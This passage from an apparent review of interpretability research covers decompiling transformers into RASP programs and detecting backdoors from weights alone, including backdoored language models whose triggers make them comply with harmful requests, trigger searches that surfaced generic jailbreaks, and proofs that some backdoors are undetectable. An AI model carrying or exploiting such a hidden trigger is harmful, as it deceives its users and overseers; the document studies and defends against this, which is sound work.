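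The start marker, an extra token at the beginning of the input, makes counting possible. An attention head can only average, so it cannot count matches directly. But if a position attends equally to the marker and to n matching letters, the marker's share of the attention is 1/(n + 1). The head's remaining weights copy only that share into the residual stream. In "hello", each l attends to the marker and two l's, so it receives 1/3, while h, e and o each receive 1/2.

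An MLP then turns the fractions into counts. In Baker's compiled network, the first layer multiplies the fraction x by 100 and adds constants that range from about −15 to −75. These constants fit thresholds halfway between neighbouring fractions. For example, the threshold between 1/2 and 1/3 is 5/12, which gives a hidden unit that computes ReLU(100x − 41.7). This unit outputs 8.3 when x is 1/2 and 0 when x is 1/3. The second layer has alternating positive and negative weights, which cancel the signals for every count except the correct one. For the letter l, the "count is 2" slot ends up at 1.

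### Programs by the hundred thousand

Tracr compiles programs into transformers, so any set of programs can provide a set of labelled transformers. However, sensible programs are hard to obtain. *TracrBench* (2024) collected 121, far fewer than a meta-model needs. Language models wrote them, with human help where they failed, and the leading models of the time found the task difficult.

Baker therefore generated programs at random, as did Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. Both generators start with the tokens and positions as variables, then repeatedly pick an operation, apply it to existing variables of a suitable type, and add the result to the variables. Baker's generator then finds the longest chain of operations and removes every line that doesn't affect its result. Generating a program took about 10 milliseconds and compiling it about 200, so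 one machine with 12 threads could make 800,000 pairs of weights and code in under a day.

The programs are valid but often trivial or redundant. A random test such as x < 6 is always true if x can only be 1 to 5, and Baker found that many programs, especially long ones, gave the same output whatever the input. Thurnherr and Riesen chose each operation about as often as it appears in handwritten programs. Even so, about 60% of the 10,000 programs they tested on 1,000 inputs behaved identically to at least one other program.

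### Learned decompilers

Tracr follows fixed rules, so a programmer could write an exact inverse by hand. Baker decided against this because the inverse would work only on Tracr's own output, whereas a trained meta-model might generalise to less tidy weights.

Baker's decompiler uses the architecture of GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, and was trained on about 900,000 compiled transformers. Its input is a compiled transformer's weights, split into chunks of up to 512 numbers, each labelled with the type of block it came from. For every line of code it predicts five tokens: the operation, three arguments and the name of the result. Independent lines of a program can appear in any order, so Baker sorted them by their depth in the computation to give each program a single correct form.

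On held-out programs, the decompiler got 73.04% of tokens right but reproduced only 0.4% of programs exactly. Even on its training data, it reproduced 10% of programs exactly.

Many errors involved Map. Tracr merges operations that can run in parallel into one MLP, and the decompiler then often missed a Map beside an Aggregate, or predicted one Map where there were two. The scoring exaggerated these errors, because a missing line shifts all the later lines and they count as wrong too. The scoring was lenient in other respects, because operations with fewer than three arguments leave blank slots that are easy to predict once the operation is known. Token accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much of a program the decompiler recovered.

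Thurnherr and Riesen trained their decompiler on 533,000 pairs of weights and programs, with programs of 5 to 12 lines. They modelled it on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. One half takes in the weights, with each weight matrix as one token, and the other half writes the code token by token. They tested it on 1,000 further programs in two ways. In one test, the decompiler predicted each token after seeing the correct code up to that point. In the other, it saw its own earlier output instead, as it would in real use.

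| Result | With the correct code so far | With its own code so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Same outputs as the original program | 41% | 73% |

The 73% in this table is the share of decompiled programs that computed the same function as the original, whether or not the code was the same. Baker's 73% measures something else. One decompiled program used the absolute value of x where the original replaced negative numbers with zero. Both versions were correct because x was a count and never negative. The decompiler probably did better with its own code because later lines could fit the choices it had made in earlier ones.

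Functional equivalence is the more useful measure, but the test programs came from the same generator as the training programs. Many random programs compute the same function, so a decompiler could sometimes match the outputs without recovering how the original program computed them. About 5% of the programs in the sample of 10,000 were also exact duplicates, and a new program is more likely to have a duplicate among 533,000 programs than among 10,000. Unless Thurnherr and Riesen removed such duplicates, the code of some test programs was also in the training data.

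It reproduced 26% of programs exactly, still far above Baker's 0.4%. Its programs were shorter, which makes an exact match much more likely. If errors were independent, a decompiler with 99% token accuracy would get a 20-token program exactly right 82% of the time, but a 48-token program only 62% of the time. Baker's decompiler also predicted all the tokens at once, and Baker suggested predicting them one by one as an improvement.

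*Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability*, by Langosco, Alex and colleagues, including Baker (2024), presents a third decompiler. According to Atkinson, they trained meta-models to generate RASP code from Tracr-compiled transformers and to detect backdoors in image classifiers, the subject of their earlier workshop paper.

### Compiled weights and learned weights

All three decompilers worked on networks that researchers had built to mirror RASP programs, as Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. None was tried on an ordinary trained transformer. Baker's presentation slides list a test on some weights of BERT, a Google language model, as a next step, but the thesis reports no such test.

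There is good reason to expect poor results, because compiled weights are sparse and regular, while Thurnherr and Riesen describe learned weights as dense and unstructured. Their decompiler also has about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it reads, and at that ratio the method could not be used on large models. *Tracr* acknowledges its limits in expressivity, efficiency and realism, and predicts that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

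Baker tried to narrow the gap with the two intermediate populations, the compressed networks and those trained to imitate compiled ones block by block. Compression is an idea from *Tracr*. A matrix W connects the original residual stream x to a compressed stream r with half as many slots, so that x = rW. If a block reads the stream through query weights Q, then xQ = r(WQ), and the compressed network can store WQ in place of Q. If a column of Q has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the same column of WQ is a whole column of W, which normally has no zeros. Compression therefore makes the weights dense while keeping the computation nearly the same.

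Baker trained W to make the compressed network imitate the compiled one. When the training compared only the outputs of individual blocks, the two networks gave the same answer 70.5% of the time on average, and some compressed networks never matched the compiled network's answer. Adding a comparison of the final outputs raised the average to 97.8%. Baker discarded compressed networks that agreed with the compiled network less than 90% of the time. Even after much optimisation, producing 150,000 compressed networks took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

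The table shows how decompilers did on held-out networks of each kind:

| Target networks | Number of networks | Tokens right | Programs at least 50% right | At least 70% right | At least 90% right | Fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73.0% | 95.4% | 58.4% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 87% | 38% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Learned block by block | 71,000 | 60.2% | 88.9% | 8.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

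The share of programs that were at least 90% right fell from 13.3% for compiled weights to 0.2% for learned weights, while the share at least half right hardly changed. The drop in nearly correct programs was much steeper than the drop in the average, which was still 60% for learned weights, a result Baker calls impressive. A decompiler that had learned what random programs usually look like, and picked up only coarse features from the weights, would produce roughly this pattern.

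The populations of networks also shrank as the weights became more realistic, so it's unclear how much of the decline comes from the weights themselves. On the compressed networks, Baker's decompilers memorised their training examples even after he cut the decompilers from 377 million weights to 42 million. The problem eased only at 10 million. Baker could not tell whether the compression or something else in the data caused the lower accuracy.

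More importantly, Baker trained a separate decompiler for each kind of network. The 60% therefore shows what is possible when the training networks resemble the test networks. It does not show whether a decompiler trained on compiled weights can read learned ones. Baker proposed training the compiled-weight decompiler further on the other two kinds, which would need fewer of the harder-to-produce networks, but left this for future work.

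More realistic training would make the labels less reliable, because researchers can be less certain which program a network runs when its training is less constrained. For example, if a ten-line random program always outputs 1, a network trained only to match its outputs can learn to output 1 and ignore the rest of the program. The ten-line program would then be the wrong label. Matching every block prevents this shortcut but makes the networks less like ordinary ones.

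One proposal for keeping the labels reliable is strict interchange intervention training. During training, researchers run a network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check that the output changes as it would in the compiled original. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a set of 86 programs with transformers trained this way, whose weights are supposed to be more realistic than Baker's compressed ones. The set could be used to test a decompiler, but it is probably too small to train one, since Baker's smallest training population had 71,000 networks.

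*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) takes the opposite approach and changes the transformer to suit the programming language. Its modified transformer learns from data in the usual way but can only learn weights that correspond to a valid program, so software can convert the result into code automatically. The method needs no meta-model, but it cannot explain existing networks because a network has to be trained in this restricted form from the beginning.

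### Extracting programs from trained transformers

Huang and colleagues decompile ordinary transformers without a meta-model. They rewrite the network as a very long program, then shorten it while checking that it still behaves like the network. The program is written in D-RASP, their dialect of RASP, in which attention can be spread unevenly over many positions, as in real transformers.

The rewriting relies on the fact that everything in a transformer's residual stream comes from the input's tokens and positions. Let t be a list with a 1 for the token at some position and zeros elsewhere, and let p do the same for the position itself. Before the first layer, the residual stream there is Et + Pp, where E and P are weight matrices. An attention head with query weights Q and key weights K scores how strongly this position should attend to another one, with token t′ and position p′:

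(Et + Pp)ᵀQᵀK(Et′ + Pp′) = tᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)t′ + tᵀ(EᵀQᵀKP)p′ + pᵀ(PᵀQᵀKE)t′ + pᵀ(PᵀQᵀKP)p′

Each bracket on the right is a table that a person can read. For example, EᵀQᵀKE has one row and one column per token, like the table for "hello" above. The multiplication removes the slots of the residual stream, so their order no longer matters. Learned weights are hard to read because they mix many variables in the same slots, but this mixing no longer matters either.

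Huang and colleagues repeat this expansion layer by layer. They prove that the resulting program matches the transformer exactly if layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position, can be replaced by a fixed linear operation. In practice, they train the replacement and check whether the network still works.

The full program is far too long to be useful, since every route that information can take through the layers needs its own variable. A network with one layer of four heads gives 56 lines, and one with four such layers gives 16,201,616. The procedure therefore simplifies the program in three ways:

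1. It attaches an adjustable gate to each connection and trains the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original's. To keep this manageable, it expands and prunes the program in stages.
2. It tries to replace each MLP with a simple function from a library, such as one that picks out the largest entry in a list.
3. It tries to replace each table of attention scores with a standard one, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position".

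A decompilation counts as successful if the program gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs, at every position scored during training.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on small GPT-2-style transformers. Each had learned one task, such as sorting numbers or recognising correctly nested brackets, from inputs of up to 50 tokens. The researchers also tested the transformers on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens, because earlier theory had suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task.

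Both networks in the size example had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, and both yielded the same three-line program. It averages the token lists over all positions and picks the largest entry. For "hello", leaving out special tokens, the averages are 0.2 for h, e and o and 0.4 for l, so the answer is l. For copying a string without repeated tokens, the extracted program first records the preceding token at each position. It then finds the position whose recorded token matches the current token and outputs the token there. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, by analysing language models by hand.

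Some programs still need human interpretation. The sorting program contains an attention table and an MLP that matched nothing in the library, and Huang and colleagues worked out what each does by inspecting inputs and outputs. The table makes each number attend mostly to the next larger one, and the MLP turns the result into a definite choice.

The results depended strongly on whether a network generalised to longer inputs:

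| Kind of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Did not generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 8 tasks, decompiled | 3 tasks, not decompiled |
| Formal languages | 14 languages, 9 decompiled | 3 languages, not decompiled |

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) writes that networks that fail on longer inputs cannot be decompiled. But the paper's appendix reports that some, though not all, of these networks could be decompiled when Huang and colleagues required the program to match the network only on inputs of the training length.

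Huang and colleagues regard the failures on networks that don't generalise as a discovery about transformers rather than a weakness of the method, since such networks may have no short program to find. They may be right, but a failed decompilation is weak evidence that no short program exists, because the method also failed on five languages where the networks did generalise. Among the bracket languages, it found similar programs for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12. The network for depth 3 may well have learned a similar algorithm, but decompilation failed because the method could not replace its layer normalisation.

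Even a successful decompilation can omit rare behaviour. The gates keep connections that matter on the sampled inputs, so pruning would probably remove a component that acts only on a rare trigger, and the shortened program could still pass the 90% test. D-RASP therefore shares the main weakness of methods that depend on running the network, even though it starts from the weights.

D-RASP is not trained on a population of networks, so the question of whether a meta-model generalises from compiled networks to learned ones does not arise. Instead, it requires a new optimisation and suitable inputs for each network. Its programs could perhaps serve as labels for training a meta-model on ordinary weights, but only for networks that D-RASP can already decompile.

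Huang and colleagues did not apply the method to large language models, most of which also encode positions differently from GPT-2. They think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because its training data is so varied. Individual skills may be easier to describe, and the induction heads found in real language models suggest that these models use short programs for at least some skills.

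## Detecting backdoors from weights alone

Detecting a backdoor is much easier than recovering a program, because the meta-model only has to output yes or no. It is also more useful than predicting accuracy, because running the network is enough to measure its accuracy but rarely reveals a backdoor unless the input contains the trigger.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. In some of them, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Their companion post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports that most of these models showed no sign of the planted behaviour without the trigger. Scores on three of four standard benchmarks also barely changed.

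Hughes and colleagues then searched for the triggers, assuming the defender already knows which behaviour to look for. Methods that optimise a prompt to produce that behaviour never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found generic jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. Trying candidate words one by one recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had included the trigger in their list of about 24,000 candidates, and they expect the method to fail on triggers more complex than a word or short phrase. A detector that reads weights would not need to know the trigger or the behaviour.

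### Linear classifiers

Early results suggested that detecting backdoors from weights might be easy. In *MLDS* (2021), simple classifiers trained on 800 clean and 800 backdoored networks per task distinguished the two with high accuracy on four of five tasks.

Langosco and colleagues trained a neural meta-model on their roughly 4,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers. It detected backdoors with more than 99% accuracy when the test networks had the same kind of trigger as the training networks. For other kinds of trigger, the paper's abstract reports "some success" but gives no figure.

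Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tried a much simpler detector ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). They used logistic regression, which multiplies each weight of the target network by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c·θ + b)))

Here θ is the list of the target network's weights, and the coefficients c and the constant b come from fitting the formula to labelled networks. Most networks have too many weights for a reliable fit, so the researchers first tested how well each weight alone separates clean from backdoored networks. They kept the 1,000 weights whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5.

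The best way to prepare the weights depended on how the target networks were initialised. When all began as copies of one existing model, Huster and colleagues subtracted that model's weights from each network's and used the difference. When the networks began from random weights, the permutation problem returned, so the researchers sorted the numbers within each weight matrix from smallest to largest. Sorting keeps every value but, like summary statistics, discards which unit connects to which.

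In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, where all the networks started from random weights, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers, from 0.71 to 1.00 for CIFAR-10 classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers. For a fourth group, the AUROC was 1.00 with or without sorting. Among image classifiers fine-tuned from a common model, sorting discarded useful information, and the AUROC for ResNets fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

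The larger test was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In each round, participants received labelled networks and submitted a detector, which a server ran on networks they had not seen. Huster and colleagues used one method throughout, while their competitors generally tailored theirs to the round:

| Round | Target networks' task | AUROC of the linear classifier | Best competing AUROC |
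|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the test networks had different triggers from the training networks and came from a different distribution. The linear classifier did barely better than guessing. Only one competitor scored above 0.8, using a form of trigger inversion. This method searches for an input change that sets off the backdoor, so it has to run the network. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.76 for a permutation-symmetric network on an object-detection round of February 2023, probably round 13. This detector used statistics about misclassified inputs, so it did not work from weights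 alone either.

The linear classifier can sometimes detect backdoors with a trigger it was not trained on. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small clothing classifiers, some clean and the rest backdoored with one of two triggers, a checkerboard or a watermark. Detectors trained on one trigger reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 1.00 on the other, provided the weights were sorted. However, the dataset, architecture and training procedure stayed the same, whereas round 13 changed more than the trigger.

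### What the classifier detects

The linear classifier takes a weighted sum of 1,000 numbers, which cannot compute what a network would do on a particular input. It must therefore detect some statistical trace that planting a backdoor tends to leave in the weights. Langosco and colleagues' meta-model could have found the mechanism that responds to the trigger, but its 99% accuracy is not evidence of this, because much simpler methods score about as well on similar tasks.

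Defenders could rely on a single trace in the weights if every backdoor left it. The size of the weights is an obvious candidate, because a backdoored network has to react strongly to a small trigger. Huster and colleagues tested this on TrojAI's image classifiers and found that the average size of the weight matrices separated clean from backdoored networks no better than chance. A more flexible classifier, given the size of each matrix separately, was right 64% of the time. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that similar measures separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly. Because the results differ so much between collections, these measures probably reflect how the researchers made the networks more than anything common to backdoors.

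The trace could also be a side effect of how the backdoor was planted. Hughes and colleagues found that planting backdoors made their models more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, and they doubt that anyone would deploy models attacked so crudely. A detector trained on such models might learn to recognise this damage and miss backdoors that don't cause it.

Linear classification also needs labelled networks of the same architecture to train on, about 50 by Huster and colleagues' estimate. They also suspect that weight analysis works less well on networks with far more capacity than their task requires. If so, backdoors in large language models would be difficult to detect this way.

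### Singular values of LoRA adapters

Detectors for language models mostly examine LoRA adapters, which people download from public sites and add to a model. Recent detectors summarise each adapter by its singular values. An adapter adds a product of two matrices, BA, to a weight matrix. This product is a sum of links, each from one input direction to one output direction. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the strengths of these links, from strongest to weakest, and a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero values for each weight matrix. They depend only on the product BA, not on the choice of B and A.

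Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that a backdoor usually connects a simple trigger to a simple response, so a single link should dominate the change. An ordinary task should spread its change over more links. Several statistics measure this. The table applies them to two invented adapters whose singular values both add up to 10:

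| Statistic | Definition | Values 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Values 3, 3, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm (overall size) | √(Σσᵢ²) | 8.09 | 5.10 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Spectral entropy, H | −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 0.71 | 1.37 |
| Effective rank | e^H | 2.03 | 3.92 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.02 | 2.89 |

In the first adapter, one link accounts for most of the effect, so its concentration is high, its entropy is low, and both measures of rank are lower than the second adapter's. Another common statistic, kurtosis, is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

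Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calculated five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the concentration, the entropy and the kurtosis of the matrix entries. They fitted a logistic regression to the resulting 20 numbers per adapter. For each of three language models, they used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to build the detector, and another 50 of each to test it. The detector classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

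The test adapters used new random seeds but the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, so this perfect score covers only the mildest distribution shift. Each language model also needed its own detector. The best single statistic was kurtosis for Llama (average AUROC 0.98), concentration for Qwen (0.83) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The Frobenius norm never averaged more than 0.61. The researchers conclude that backdoored adapters for different models do not form one recognisable cluster.

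One of their experiments came closer to reading what a backdoor does. The planted response was the word "HACKED", and for the Llama adapters they translated the output direction of the strongest link into a ranked list of 20 words. When 5% of an adapter's training examples were poisoned, a word from the "HACK" family ranked about fifth on average. No such word appeared for clean adapters, and one rarely appeared when only 1% of the examples were poisoned. The detector still classified the 1% adapters correctly, so it does not depend on the planted word appearing in the list.

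### Known and unseen attacks

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a detector handles a kind of attack missing from its training data. It used PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters that accompanied an earlier detector, PEFTGuard. This detector is a neural meta-model that reads the full changes to two attention matrices in every layer, and *PEFTGuard* (2024) reported that it could detect unknown attacks without retraining.

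Z-PEFT reads far less. It calculates 16 numbers for each attention head in each layer: the eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics, including all those in the table above. In a 7-billion-weight Llama model, this replaces the 16.8 million entries of one matrix with 512 numbers. A logistic regression then produces the score.

The main comparison used four attacks on adapters for classifying news articles. The attacks use different kinds of trigger, such as an inserted sentence, a grammatical structure or a writing style.

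| Training and test attacks | Z-PEFT (AUROC) | PEFTGuard (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.996 to 1.000 |
| One attack in training, another in the test (average of 12 pairs) | 0.872 | 0.815 |
| Three attacks in training, the fourth in the test (average) | 0.943 | 0.840 |

Both detectors are almost perfect on known attacks and clearly worse on unseen ones. Scores on unseen attacks also vary widely. Z-PEFT scored 0.996 on grammatical triggers after training on writing styles, but only 0.601 on the RIPPLE attack after training on grammatical triggers. Training on three attacks raised the average score mainly because the defender no longer had to guess which single attack was best to train on. A defender who could always choose the best one would do just as well by training on it alone (0.945).

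Z-PEFT's advantage suggests that summarising the weights helps detect unseen attacks, perhaps because a detector that reads every entry can learn more details specific to the training attacks. However, the comparison is not quite even, because Pitzalis and colleagues limited PEFTGuard to 24 hours of training in the three-attack experiment, enough for almost three passes through the data.

They also tested the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which had scored perfectly on its creators' own adapters. It averaged 0.479 on unseen attacks, slightly worse than guessing. It also scored only 0.41 to 0.64 on three attacks that it had trained on, so poor generalisation does not fully explain its failure. The tested version may have been weaker than the original. Pitzalis and colleagues describe it as using five statistics for all the attention matrices together, whereas the original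 uses 20, and PADBench contains only two of the four matrices that the original uses.

In a broader experiment, Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of datasets, attacks, ranks and varieties of LoRA, then left out one ingredient at a time. The overall AUROC was 0.9986 when the training mixture included every ingredient. The table shows how the score changed when one was missing:

| Ingredient | AUROC when included in training | AUROC when left out |
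|---|---|---|
| Writing-style trigger | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| RIPPLE | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| Inserted-sentence trigger | 0.983 | 0.936 |
| Grammatical trigger | 0.987 | 0.878 |
| Alpaca attack | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| AdaLoRA adapters | 1.000 | 0.263 |

The two largest drops occurred where the detector had scored 1.000 with the ingredient included, so its success on familiar networks did not predict these drops. The Alpaca attack was hard to detect even though the training mixture contained another attack on the same dataset.

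The detector seems to rely on a shortcut that fails on AdaLoRA, a variety of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. This adjustment has nothing to do with backdoors but affects the singular values. The detector's AUROC on AdaLoRA was 0.263, so it mostly ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Reversing its scores would help, but a defender would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know that. The detector handled other format changes well, scoring at least 0.99 on each of the other four varieties of LoRA and at least 0.96 on each unseen rank.

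Even a detector that ranks adapters well needs a threshold for flagging them as backdoored. For their accuracy figures, Pitzalis and colleagues set this threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a defender would not know. They also caution that backdoors outside the benchmark may look different. Neither they nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knows how it works.

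All these detectors learn from labelled backdoors and output only a score. Kabra and colleagues' Weight Oracle learned from harmless flaws instead. Other meta-models are designed to describe a hidden behaviour in words.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Better training data cannot remove every limit on detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can backdoor certain networks so that no efficient procedure can tell them from clean ones noticeably better than guessing, even given the architecture, weights and training data. A meta-model is an efficient procedure, so its AUROC on these networks would stay close to 0.5 whatever its design.

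The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. It covers only models that learn over "random features", where the first stage of the network is random and training adjusts only what comes after it. It does not establish that ordinary deep networks, in which training adjusts every layer, can contain backdoors of this kind. The result is much broader for defenders who can only run a model, because the paper shows how to give any classifier a backdoor that they cannot detect.

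The theorem is compatible with the high scores earlier in this section because it proves only that some undetectable backdoors exist, and the detectors were tested on backdoors that researchers planted by ordinary training on poisoned examples. However, it means that no efficient detector can guarantee that a network is clean if the attacker might have used any method.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more hopeful result for backdoors that enter a network only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The attacker labels a set of inputs using a rule that decides whether an input contains a trigger, then trains a network on them. If the attack succeeds, the network responds to new inputs according to the rule, so the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running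 the same procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction, which is consistent with the theory.

The theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule and assumes the defender already has representative examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Someone screening a downloaded adapter usually has none, and Kaneko notes that detecting a backdoor is a separate problem.

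## Training a language model to answer questions about raw weights

The Weight Oracle, which Kabra and colleagues presented in October 2026, is a language model that answers questions in English about a small network's weights. Unlike the detectors in the previous section, it trains without any backdoored networks. In phase one, it learns to calculate what a target network would output. In phase two, it learns to diagnose harmless flaws, and the researchers then test it on backdoored networks.

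### Weights as tokens

Each target network is a single-layer transformer that takes four tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, represents each as eight numbers, and assigns the sequence to one of ten classes. The layer has two attention heads and an MLP with 16 hidden units. The researchers train each target on its own random assignment of tokens to classes.

The model that reads these networks is Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which has 3.09 billion weights and 36 layers according to its developer, Qwen. It could read weights typed out as digits, but every number would then take up several tokens. Kabra and colleagues instead turn each row of each weight matrix into one token. A learned matrix P converts a row r of 8 or 16 numbers into 2,048 numbers, the width of Qwen's own tokens. They then add a learned tag τ, which identifies the matrix that the row came from:

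token = Pr + τ

These weight tokens go into the language model together with a question in ordinary text.

The oracle never receives the target's embedding table, which maps each of the 1,000 tokens to a list of eight numbers. It therefore cannot determine which token produces which list, so it could not identify a backdoor's trigger even if it decoded the rest of the network perfectly.

### Learning to multiply

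The basic operation of a neural network is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. Multiplying a matrix W by a vector h means taking the dot product of h with each row of W.

Kabra and colleagues first gave the language model a random ten-row matrix and a random vector, and asked which row had the largest dot product with the vector. They drew new numbers at every step, so memorising old examples was useless. Accuracy stayed at about 10%, the rate for guessing, for some 2,000 steps, then jumped to about 92% around step 2,200. It did not jump when the researchers removed the tags or cut the learning rate to a third.

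They call this grokking, a term from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). The label fits loosely, because grokking in that paper is a delay between memorising a fixed set of examples and generalising from it, and the Weight Oracle experiment had no fixed set to memorise. In *Grokking*, a small transformer trained on half of a table of divisions modulo 97 got that half almost entirely right within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million to do the same on the other half.

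*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) describes a closer match, the abrupt learning of small transformers that also received new examples at every step. They stalled for a while and then improved suddenly. During the stall, they were slowly learning which positions to attend to, and giving them the finished attention pattern at the outset largely removed the stall. Qwen had to learn which weight tokens to combine with which input, so a slow search for the right attention pattern may explain its stall too. It would also explain why the tags were essential.

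### The plateau at 45%

The next task was to calculate the output of the whole MLP block in one pass through the language model:

h_out = h + W₂ · GELU(W₁h)

GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU. Accuracy reached 45% and stayed there.

The cause was the h at the start of the formula. The block adds the MLP's output to h, so h alone is often enough to predict the answer. Suppose there are two classes, h is (3, 1) and the MLP's output is (−0.5, 1). The sum is (2.5, 2), whose first entry is still the larger, so a meta-model can get the right class from h without using the weights. If the MLP's output is (−1.5, 1.5) instead, the sum is (1.5, 2.5), and h alone gives the wrong class.

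Kabra and colleagues tested this explanation with a classifier that used only h, and it scored 45.1%. The language model had evidently found the same shortcut and learned nothing useful from the MLP's weights. Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so without this comparison 45% would have looked like partial success at reading weights. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep learning come from shortcuts like this one.

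The researchers conclude that the model could not learn to chain several operations in a single pass. A transformer can in principle do such calculations, so this is a limit on learning. Dutta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention*, construct a transformer that takes another transformer's attention matrices and an input, and reproduces the attention layer's output. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (2023) describes a design that runs a smaller model and also trains it during one pass. But people worked out the weights in these constructions, and training might never produce them. The plateau may also have been temporary. Gopalani and Hu found that stalled transformers have often learned the easy part of a task, as Qwen had here, and theirs went on to learn the rest.

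### Leaving the composition to code

Kabra and colleagues got past the plateau by splitting up the calculation. For each input to the target network, the language model runs five times, each time multiplying one weight matrix by a vector. Ordinary code does everything in between, including the normalisation, GELU, bias and residual additions, and the matrix multiplication that produces the attention layer's output.

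Training had four stages. In the first three, which used random matrices, the language model learned to pick the largest dot product, then to output whole products, then to calculate the three kinds of product that attention needs. The fourth stage used trained networks. The model was already 88% to 93% accurate on them when that stage began, and by the end it was 99.0% accurate on trained networks it had not seen.

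The model's skill at multiplying a matrix by a vector transferred from random matrices to trained weights, despite the distribution shift. But the multiplication rule is the same whatever the matrix contains, and a model can apply it without knowing anything about trained networks. The transfer therefore gives little evidence about whether the model can identify properties that do depend on what training produces.

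The 99% is mostly due to the code, which specifies which matrix of the target network multiplies which vector, in what order, and what happens between the multiplications. The language model supplies only the products, which one more line of code would calculate exactly. The researchers acknowledge this. They wanted to find out whether a language model can learn to work with weights supplied as tokens at all, and the experiment shows that Qwen can retrieve the numbers accurately enough to calculate with them. But nothing in phase one required Qwen to know what a target network does.

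Later work also distinguishes reading weights from calculating with them. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes Weight Oracles as trained specialists with external computation. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) found that untrained language models benefited from a calculation tool whether or not the tool gave them the weights.

Simulation would also be of limited use for finding backdoors, even if the language model did all of it. A simulator calculates the target's output for a chosen input, so, like ordinary testing, it would reveal a backdoor only if that input triggered it.

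### Learning from harmless flaws

In phase two, Kabra and colleagues therefore trained the language model to answer questions about a target as a whole. They kept a pool of 60 target networks and replaced part of it every 100 steps. Over 29,000 steps, the oracle was trained on about 4,400 different networks, most with a deliberate flaw:

| Kind of network | Share of training | How the researchers made it |
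|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18% | Ordinary training |
| Attention flaw | 32% | Enlarged the value and output matrices, or added one strong link to them |
| Shortcut | 16% | Trained one token to produce one class, or favoured a class according to position |
| Other | 34% | Disabled some MLP units, added noise, enlarged part of the final classifier, or left the network untrained |

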